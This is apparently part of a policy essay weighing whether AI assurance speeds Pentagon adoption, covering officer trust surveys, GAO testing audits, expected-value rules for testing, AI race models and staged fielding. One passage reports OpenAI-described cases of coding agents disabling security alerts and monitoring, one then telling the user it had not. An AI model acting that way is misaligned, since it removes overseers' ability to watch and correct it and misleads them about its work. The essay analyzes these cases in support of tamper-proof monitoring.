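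Surveys of officers are weaker evidence than they seem. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems with different features. Their average willingness to trust a system rose from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.70 at the highest. It was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with people. Their trust did not depend on whether China or an ally had adopted the technology, so competition alone did not increase it.

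But Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. That makes the decision to use a system part of trusting it, so the survey can't show that trust leads to use. The officers had also never used the systems they were asked about. No published study appears to have followed officers over time to see whether those who trusted a system more went on to use it more.

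People can also support AI without trusting it. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) surveyed Americans for *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* and found that support for AI exceeded trust in it, partly because people feared missing out and expected later versions to be more trustworthy. An officer could adopt a system for the same reasons.

The Pentagon could test this version fairly cheaply by giving half of its targeting teams a new image recognizer with a detailed report on what it gets right and wrong, giving the other half only the software, and comparing how much they use it three months later. If the software is good and both groups use it equally, evidence of reliability doesn't affect how much they use it. If the software is bad, the teams with the report should use it less, and the assurance would have worked even though it slowed adoption.

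### Early testing avoids late rework

The best-supported argument that assurance speeds adoption is that early testing prevents later delays. If testers find a fault during design, engineers may only have to change a drawing or some code. Once the supplier has built the system and the service has trained its crews, fixing the same fault can require new parts, new manuals and another round of trials.

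The main evidence is GAO's December 2025 audit of weapons testing. Major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from about 10 years in 2019. Officials often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO instead calls testing the "canary in the coal mine", because programs often start with unrealistic plans that assume the weapon will do well in its tests. When it does badly, costs rise and schedules slip. If GAO is right, removing the tests would hide the weapon's problems without fixing them.

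GAO also looked at companies that quickly develop complex products combining hardware and software. They build a basic version, test it with users and improve it in repeated cycles. GAO recommends four of their practices to the Pentagon:

- involve testers from the start, including in the plan for buying the system;
- test repeatedly instead of once at the end;
- use "digital twins", which are detailed virtual copies of a system;
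- keep getting feedback from users.

The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of this advice, but its policies for major weapons and fast-track programs largely left it out.

Whether an early test saves time depends on how likely it is to find a fault. Suppose the test takes a month, and a fault takes one month to fix if testers find it then, but seven months if they find it just before fielding. The early test saves time on average if the chance of such a fault, p, is more than one in six (1 + p < 7p). New weapons probably exceed that threshold easily. An early test may not save time on a chatbot, because engineers can often fix its faults quickly at any stage.

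The evidence is also limited because GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with good practice but did not measure how many months early testing saves. The companies it studied may be fast for other reasons, such as not having to wait for Congress to approve their budgets. Early testing can prevent late rework only if someone would otherwise have found the fault and insisted on a repair before fielding. If the Pentagon drops the later test, an early test adds time before delivery without saving any. It could still let users rely on the system sooner, because they would otherwise discover the fault themselves.

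This version would be wrong if programs that tested early took as long overall as similar programs that tested late. The Pentagon could soon have some cases to compare. It agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected one, which would have required its test plans to include agreements with users on continuing feedback. According to GAO, all 13 were still open in March 2026, and most of the planned policy changes were due by the end of 2026 or 2027.

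### Clear rules free cautious officials

An official may lose a career for approving a tool that later leaks secrets but will seldom face consequences for refusing a useful one. When the rules are vague, the safe choice is to wait. A rule that defines sufficient evidence lets the official approve the tool and point to the rule if something goes wrong.

Lushenko's survey fits this account. Officers trusted AI more when it came with regulatory oversight, whether American or international. He found a weaker link between trust and congressional approval, which he suggests may help shield commanders from blame. The officers surveyed do not approve software, but their answers suggest that oversight is not only an obstacle.

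Some evidence also supports Emil Michael's statement that the Pentagon's rules were unclear before GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in November 2024 that CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its 2023 adoption strategy. CDAO finished the plan before the final report was published.

The October 2026 audit found a similar gap. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organizers were busy with guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during that time that collaboration would have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, were building their own oversight system and had trouble learning what others were doing. They wanted more guidance, but GAO does not say how much the lack of it delayed them.

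The weakness of this version is that a rule can be clear without requiring any assurance. If the Pentagon told every office that it could use any approved chatbot for unclassified work, officials would know what they were allowed to do. Advocates of speed could therefore accept the whole argument and ask for simpler rules with fewer tests. The argument supports assurance mainly where failure would be serious, because permission to field an untested targeting system would give an official little protection if the system killed friendly troops.

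To refute this version, someone would have to show that offices with clear guidance approved similar tools no faster than offices without it.

### Allies share systems they can verify

An ally that connects its air defenses to an American system risks shooting down its own aircraft if the system is wrong. The ally will want evidence that the system works, and if it can use American test results, it doesn't have to repeat every trial.

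The Pentagon has tried to make this possible. Hicks said in 2024 that allies were using its guidelines and toolkits, and that almost 60 countries had endorsed the declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Johnson's slides describe a portal for sharing and reusing test tools and documents. But signing a declaration commits a country to much less than connecting a missile battery does, and none of this shows that an ally adopted or shared a system sooner because of the evidence behind it.

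The Pentagon's own experience gives reason to doubt this version of the claim. The armed services often redo each other's security reviews even though they are supposed to accept them, and a foreign military has more reason to be cautious. This version is the weakest of the four, though mostly for lack of evidence. One could test it by checking whether allies connect to well-documented systems sooner than to poorly documented ones. If they mostly follow whatever the US military already uses, the claim is wrong.

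### Who decides what "trustworthy" means

All four versions assume some standard for what counts as trustworthy or good enough, and people disagree about who should set it. Plummer (2025), in *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong*, distinguishes three groups, each of which would spend the money differently. Engineers would emphasize technical security, such as protection against an enemy who corrupts the training data. Operators would want a system that is easy to use and reliable in battle. Lawyers and policy staff would want explanations, human control, and systems that work with those of allies.

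Plummer, a former Army officer who works at Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks operators should decide which AI can be trusted. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* warns that engineers could produce systems that are "elegant, secure… and brittle", or invest heavily in systems that the military can never fully field. Its example is radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. Plummer would judge an AI system by criteria such as whether it works on a poor network, reduces its user's mental load, and fails gracefully.

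These are good questions, and an engineer who works only in the laboratory could easily miss them. But operators can't easily notice some failures, such as when the software misses a launcher that they never saw themselves. They can also trust a system too much, as the Army did with Patriot's automatic mode.

Plummer also says that under the operators' definition, adoption is the measure of trustworthiness. Trustworthy systems would then spread faster by definition, so their faster spread would not show whether assurance helped. GenAI.mil would count as trustworthy because many people use it, whatever its error rate.

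The practical disagreement is smaller than the title suggests. Plummer wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system goes into production, alongside cybersecurity and operational testing. This extra step could slow some systems down. Kane and Chaudhry want independent testers to compare AI systems' accuracy with that of human analysts, and to study how closely operators check a system's output when working at combat speed. The two proposals fit together well if operators choose the tasks and say which failures would matter most, and engineers measure how often those failures happen.

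Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". That is a sensible aim for a targeting system, but effectiveness doesn't cover everything in the Pentagon's ethical principles. For example, a program that tracked innocent people very accurately would be effective but not responsible.

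### Adoption without much assurance

The strongest evidence against the general claim is GenAI.mil. Its user base grew enormously while the Responsible AI Division was mostly vacant and the test office was shrinking. DefenseScoop reported that CDAO as a whole had lost many senior leaders and technical staff. If users needed the Pentagon's assurance before trying a chatbot, that growth should not have happened.

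Many of the chatbot's users probably trusted it because they already used similar products at home. They could also check much of the output themselves, and a badly worded memo does little harm. The case therefore shows that a low-stakes tool can spread without much official assurance. It is less informative about tools whose mistakes are hard to see or can kill someone. Trying a chatbot once is also a much weaker form of adoption than relying on it.

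Maven, a targeting system, is harder to dismiss. Its number of users doubled in 2026, even though its accuracy was well below that of human analysts in the last public figures. Some users may have seen better results than the public has, and others may have had little choice, because commanders can order a unit to use a system. A soldier who follows such an order without trusting the software may check everything twice, losing much of the time saved, or may stop checking altogether, and would count as a user either way.

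Some assurance also slows adoption. A slow security authorization delays a good program as long as a bad one, and supporters of assurance weaken their case when they deny this. Their claim that assurance speeds adoption is much more plausible for a short trial that starts early and looks for faults that would stop people from using the system.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that more testing would keep Hegseth's seven priority projects from stalling, rather than slow them down. They propose an eighth project to build up the Pentagon's staff, computing power, data and testing, with two years to show results. Its leader would report monthly on measures such as the number of engineers hired. Those figures would show whether the Pentagon had more capacity for assurance. To find out whether assurance speeds up adoption, the leader would also have to record how long units take to start relying on systems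 that went through assurance and on systems that did not.

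## Weighing the risk of delay against the risk of failure

The fourth premise of the speed argument is that delay is riskier than failure. In his January memorandum, Hegseth asked officials to accept that delay is riskier than "imperfect alignment" for chatbots and weapons alike. Whether he was right depends on the system, how it fails, and how soon the military will need it.

### What "imperfect alignment" can mean

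An imperfectly aligned model, in the technical sense, might make mistakes, refuse lawful requests, or pursue a goal its operators did not intend. Mistakes are the easiest to measure, because testers can compare the model's answers with the right ones.

Refusals are easy to notice. An officer whose model won't summarize a report on artillery can use another model or do the work by hand. Either way, the officer loses time, which could matter a lot during an operation. Officials have been much less tolerant of refusals than Hegseth's sentence implies. Two months after he wrote it, he excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems, and the government defended this partly by citing tasks Claude had refused.

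An unintended goal is harder to notice, because the model may seem to be doing its job. If a commander told an agent to reduce the number of late supply convoys, it could cancel the convoys most likely to be late. In October 2026, OpenAI described two real cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In one, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the chat history. In the other, an agent removed a program's monitoring to make the program match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

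Although these agents were writing software rather than planning strikes, Hegseth's priority projects include agents for campaign planning and office work. An officer would want to know that such an agent won't switch off an alarm to finish a routine job.

Better models won't necessarily solve all of these problems. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between harm caused by incompetent systems and harm caused by competent systems that pursue the wrong goal. A more capable model should misidentify fewer trucks, but if it has the wrong goal, it will also pursue that goal more effectively. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth says that frontier models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day". That improvement should reduce mistakes, but it is a poor reason to expect fewer unintended goals.

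The assurance standard in Trump's June order is stricter. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, AI must be reliable enough to perform as required and steerable to the commander's intent, so officials can't just assume that delay would be worse than failure.

### When another month of testing is worthwhile

A simple rule can help with this comparison. Another month of testing is worthwhile if the cost of a failure, multiplied by the fall in its probability, exceeds the benefit lost by waiting:

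C × (p₀ − p₁) > B

C is the harm from a failure, p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities before and after the extra testing, and B is the value of a month's use. Suppose a month's use is worth 1 unit and testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 4%. Waiting a month is then worthwhile only if a failure would do more than about 17 units of harm (1 ÷ 0.06), equal to 17 months of the system's normal benefit.

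A second month of testing will usually find fewer faults than the first. If it cut the chance of failure only from 4% to 3%, a failure would have to do more than 100 units of harm to justify the wait. The Pentagon should therefore test a system for one month and then field it if its failure would do 50 units of harm.

Officials can misjudge whether to keep testing if they overestimate the value of using a system a month sooner. Hegseth told them to approach risk "as if we were at war". If a month's use of a targeting system is worth 20 times as much in war as in peace, a failure would have to do about 333 peacetime units of harm to justify another month of testing. This calculation is right during a war, and US forces were at war seven weeks after he signed the memorandum. In peacetime, it would lead officials to skip tests they have time to run.

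*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case in a model of countries racing to build general AI. If governments see coming second as infinitely bad, dropping their safeguards becomes rational. In the rule above, an infinite B would mean that no finite harm from failure could justify any testing.

### A drafting tool, a targeting aid and an autonomous weapon

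Plumb and Horowitz write that AI can generate contracts in hours instead of weeks, so an office that waits for a drafting tool loses a lot of staff time every month. A fault that ruined a month's drafts might mean a loss of two units, including the rework, which is far below 17. The Pentagon should field most of these tools quickly. The main exception is an error that nobody catches before signing, such as a missing clause on data rights, but a lawyer can check for that without delaying the tool.

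For a targeting aid, the harm from a failure depends on how people use its output, as in the earlier comparison of Maven with human analysts. If a wrong label only sends a drone to take another look, the military can field the software early. If the label leads to a deadly strike on friendly troops, commanders may also stop using the system. Going two years without it would lose 24 units, enough to justify the month of testing even without counting the deaths.

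Autonomous weapons vary more in how much harm a failure would do. When a cheap drone fails, usually only the drone is lost, so the delay from a long test may do more harm than the failures it prevents. But a weapon that could start a war by accident would justify a month of testing for even a tiny reduction in risk. If testing cut the chance of such an accident from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would be worthwhile as long as the war would do more than 2,000 times as much harm as the month's delay (1 ÷ 0.0005), and a war between nuclear powers would far exceed that. Such a small risk is hard to measure, because testers would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.05% per trial.

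The rule also leaves out several effects of early fielding. Operators and engineers learn from using a system, which makes fielding it early more valuable than the month's work alone. But fielding a system years before a war also gives an enemy more time to learn how to fool it. A rival might also respond by fielding its own systems sooner.

Some people would reject the rule because it allows any risk if the benefit is large enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that shifting risk thresholds has weakened long-established principles of safety engineering, under which many AI systems would count as unsafe. Someone who wanted a fixed limit on risk would not field a system that exceeded it, however valuable a month's use would be.

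### Rivals who trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams, each reacting to the others, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

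A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If e is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, which is full safety. For two teams with μ and e both equal to 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams are half as hostile (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

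If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of a disaster rises to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to take more risk to stay ahead. A leader with a big advantage can be more careful. Hegseth's memorandum says the US military already leads its adversaries in adopting AI, and in this model it could use some of that lead for precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues say their model can apply to other technology races where finishing first is a large advantage. It fits military adoption in one important way, because two hostile governments can each field a system sooner by testing it less. If both accept the fourth premise, each may end up with riskier systems and no lead.

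But the model describes a race to build one powerful AI, which ends when a team succeeds, whereas military adoption involves thousands of systems and has no end point. Safety always lowers a team's score in the model, but testing a military image recognizer can make it more effective. A disaster in the model also hurts every team equally, while an air defense battery that shoots down its own side's aircraft helps the enemy. Armed forces therefore have more reason to be careful than the model's teams do, except about failures that would hurt both sides, such as an accidental nuclear war.

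A newer model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has no single finish line. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and the danger depends on how far the leader has outpaced progress in safety. When the hazard is low, both can keep racing indefinitely. This model is closer to military adoption, although it still concerns developers rather than armies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same model and adds that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues found almost the opposite about information, so we can't tell from these models whether rivals should reveal more about their systems.

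### Scharre on the danger of a rush

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that the perception of a race will lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems, and that this, rather than falling behind, is the real danger to each country.

He developed the argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He wrote that military AI was not yet an arms race in the usual sense, partly because the Pentagon's AI research cost about $5 billion, or 0.7% of its budget. The latest budget request for military AI is more than ten times as large, so that evidence is out of date, although the two figures probably count different things. His warning about safety doesn't depend on spending, because officials who believe they are in a race may cut corners even if it isn't technically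 an arms race.

Scharre's main example of cutting corners is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program's managers didn't know the risk they were taking to get the aircraft sooner, because they had skipped the tests that would have revealed it.

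He also argues that a program can lose years to contracting and still skip important tests, in response to people who think the Pentagon is too slow to rush anything. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

However, neither aircraft shows that competition with a rival causes shortcuts. The V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre acknowledges that armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable systems, and Kahn and colleagues think their West Point results suggest that eagerness for AI need not lead to the use of flawed systems. They add that leaders could still cause harm by ordering staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also describes pressure in both directions, since war makes delay more harmful but commanders may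 prefer a slower, reliable system if an error would be disastrous.

Hegseth's memorandum is better evidence for Scharre's argument than either aircraft. In it, Hegseth describes a race, concludes that speed wins, and tells officials to remove "blockers" in testing and other areas.

### Reasons to hurry

The best reason for haste is that a war may start soon. Steckler writes that troops facing roadside bombs urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and that hundreds died because of years of delay. A force also needs time to learn to use new equipment, so a military that waits for a perfect system might have to learn it during the war. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and in that time it had crashes linked to pilot error.

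A rival might not wait. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending rapid development argued that technological inferiority was the greatest risk, so an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow. This is a good argument if the rival's systems work. But the 2021 commission on AI expected Russia and China to test their systems less than the United States does, and thought those systems might be unsafe or unreliable. The United States would gain little by testing less too. The pace of Chinese adoption is also uncertain.

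Some faults appear only in use. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in an interview that even when a system does well in tests, nobody knows what the enemy will do. OpenAI reports that it turned failures from real use into new tests, and that models which did better on those tests then behaved more safely in use. This is a reason to give users a system early, but early use helps only if someone records the failures and corrects them.

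Ukraine has gone furthest in accepting the risk of failure to avoid delay. It cut the time for testing and approving drones from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit didn't worry about fielding bad technology, because "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This approach makes sense only for equipment as cheap and easy to replace as those drones.

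Haste can also fail to save time. The US Army's THAAD missile defense system began testing in 1995 and failed for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control caused the failures, and the Army didn't field the first system until 2008. The United States also rushed the B-29 bomber into production during World War II before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. Those losses show the harm haste can do, but they don't show that waiting would have been better, because a later bomber would have missed part of the war.

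### Fielding in stages

The Pentagon can partly avoid choosing between the risk of delay and the risk of failure by fielding a system in stages. A new targeting aid could first run in the background, where its labels can't affect a strike, while analysts do their usual work. If it did well, a few teams could use it with a person checking every detection, and more teams could follow. Before each stage, officials would decide how many errors they would accept and still move to the next one.

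Steckler similarly recommends matching the level of scrutiny to the kind of equipment. Field trials by users may be enough for cheap systems with narrow jobs, but he wants much more scrutiny for platforms that carry out complex operations. He also wants anonymous channels for troops to report failing systems without fear of reprisal.

If one targeting team in 20 uses a system, the military gets about a twentieth of the benefit and takes about a twentieth of the risk. The main gain from such a trial is what the military learns before the other 19 teams start, because the trial does not make the system safer by itself. In the earlier example, suppose a failure across all the teams would do 100 units of harm. Going straight to a month-long trial would then be better than a month of testing only if the trial revealed slightly more faults, cutting the remaining chance of failure below about 3.7%,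 compared with 4% after testing (0.05 − 0.1 × 5 − 95p > −0.04 × 100).

Fielding a weapon in stages gives much less protection when a single failure could be catastrophic. One air-defense battery can shoot down an airliner by mistake, and one mistaken attack can start a war, so the first stage for such a weapon should be an exercise without live ammunition.

Agents also need a monitor. OpenAI uses one that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. After the October incidents, a military doing the same should put the monitor where the agent can't change it.

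Hegseth's memorandum partly fits this approach, since it calls for small teams, field experiments and quick feedback. But the Pentagon would also need someone with the authority to stop a system that performed poorly in the first units to use it. The Army kept pairing Apaches with Shadow drones for years after units began leaving the drones behind.
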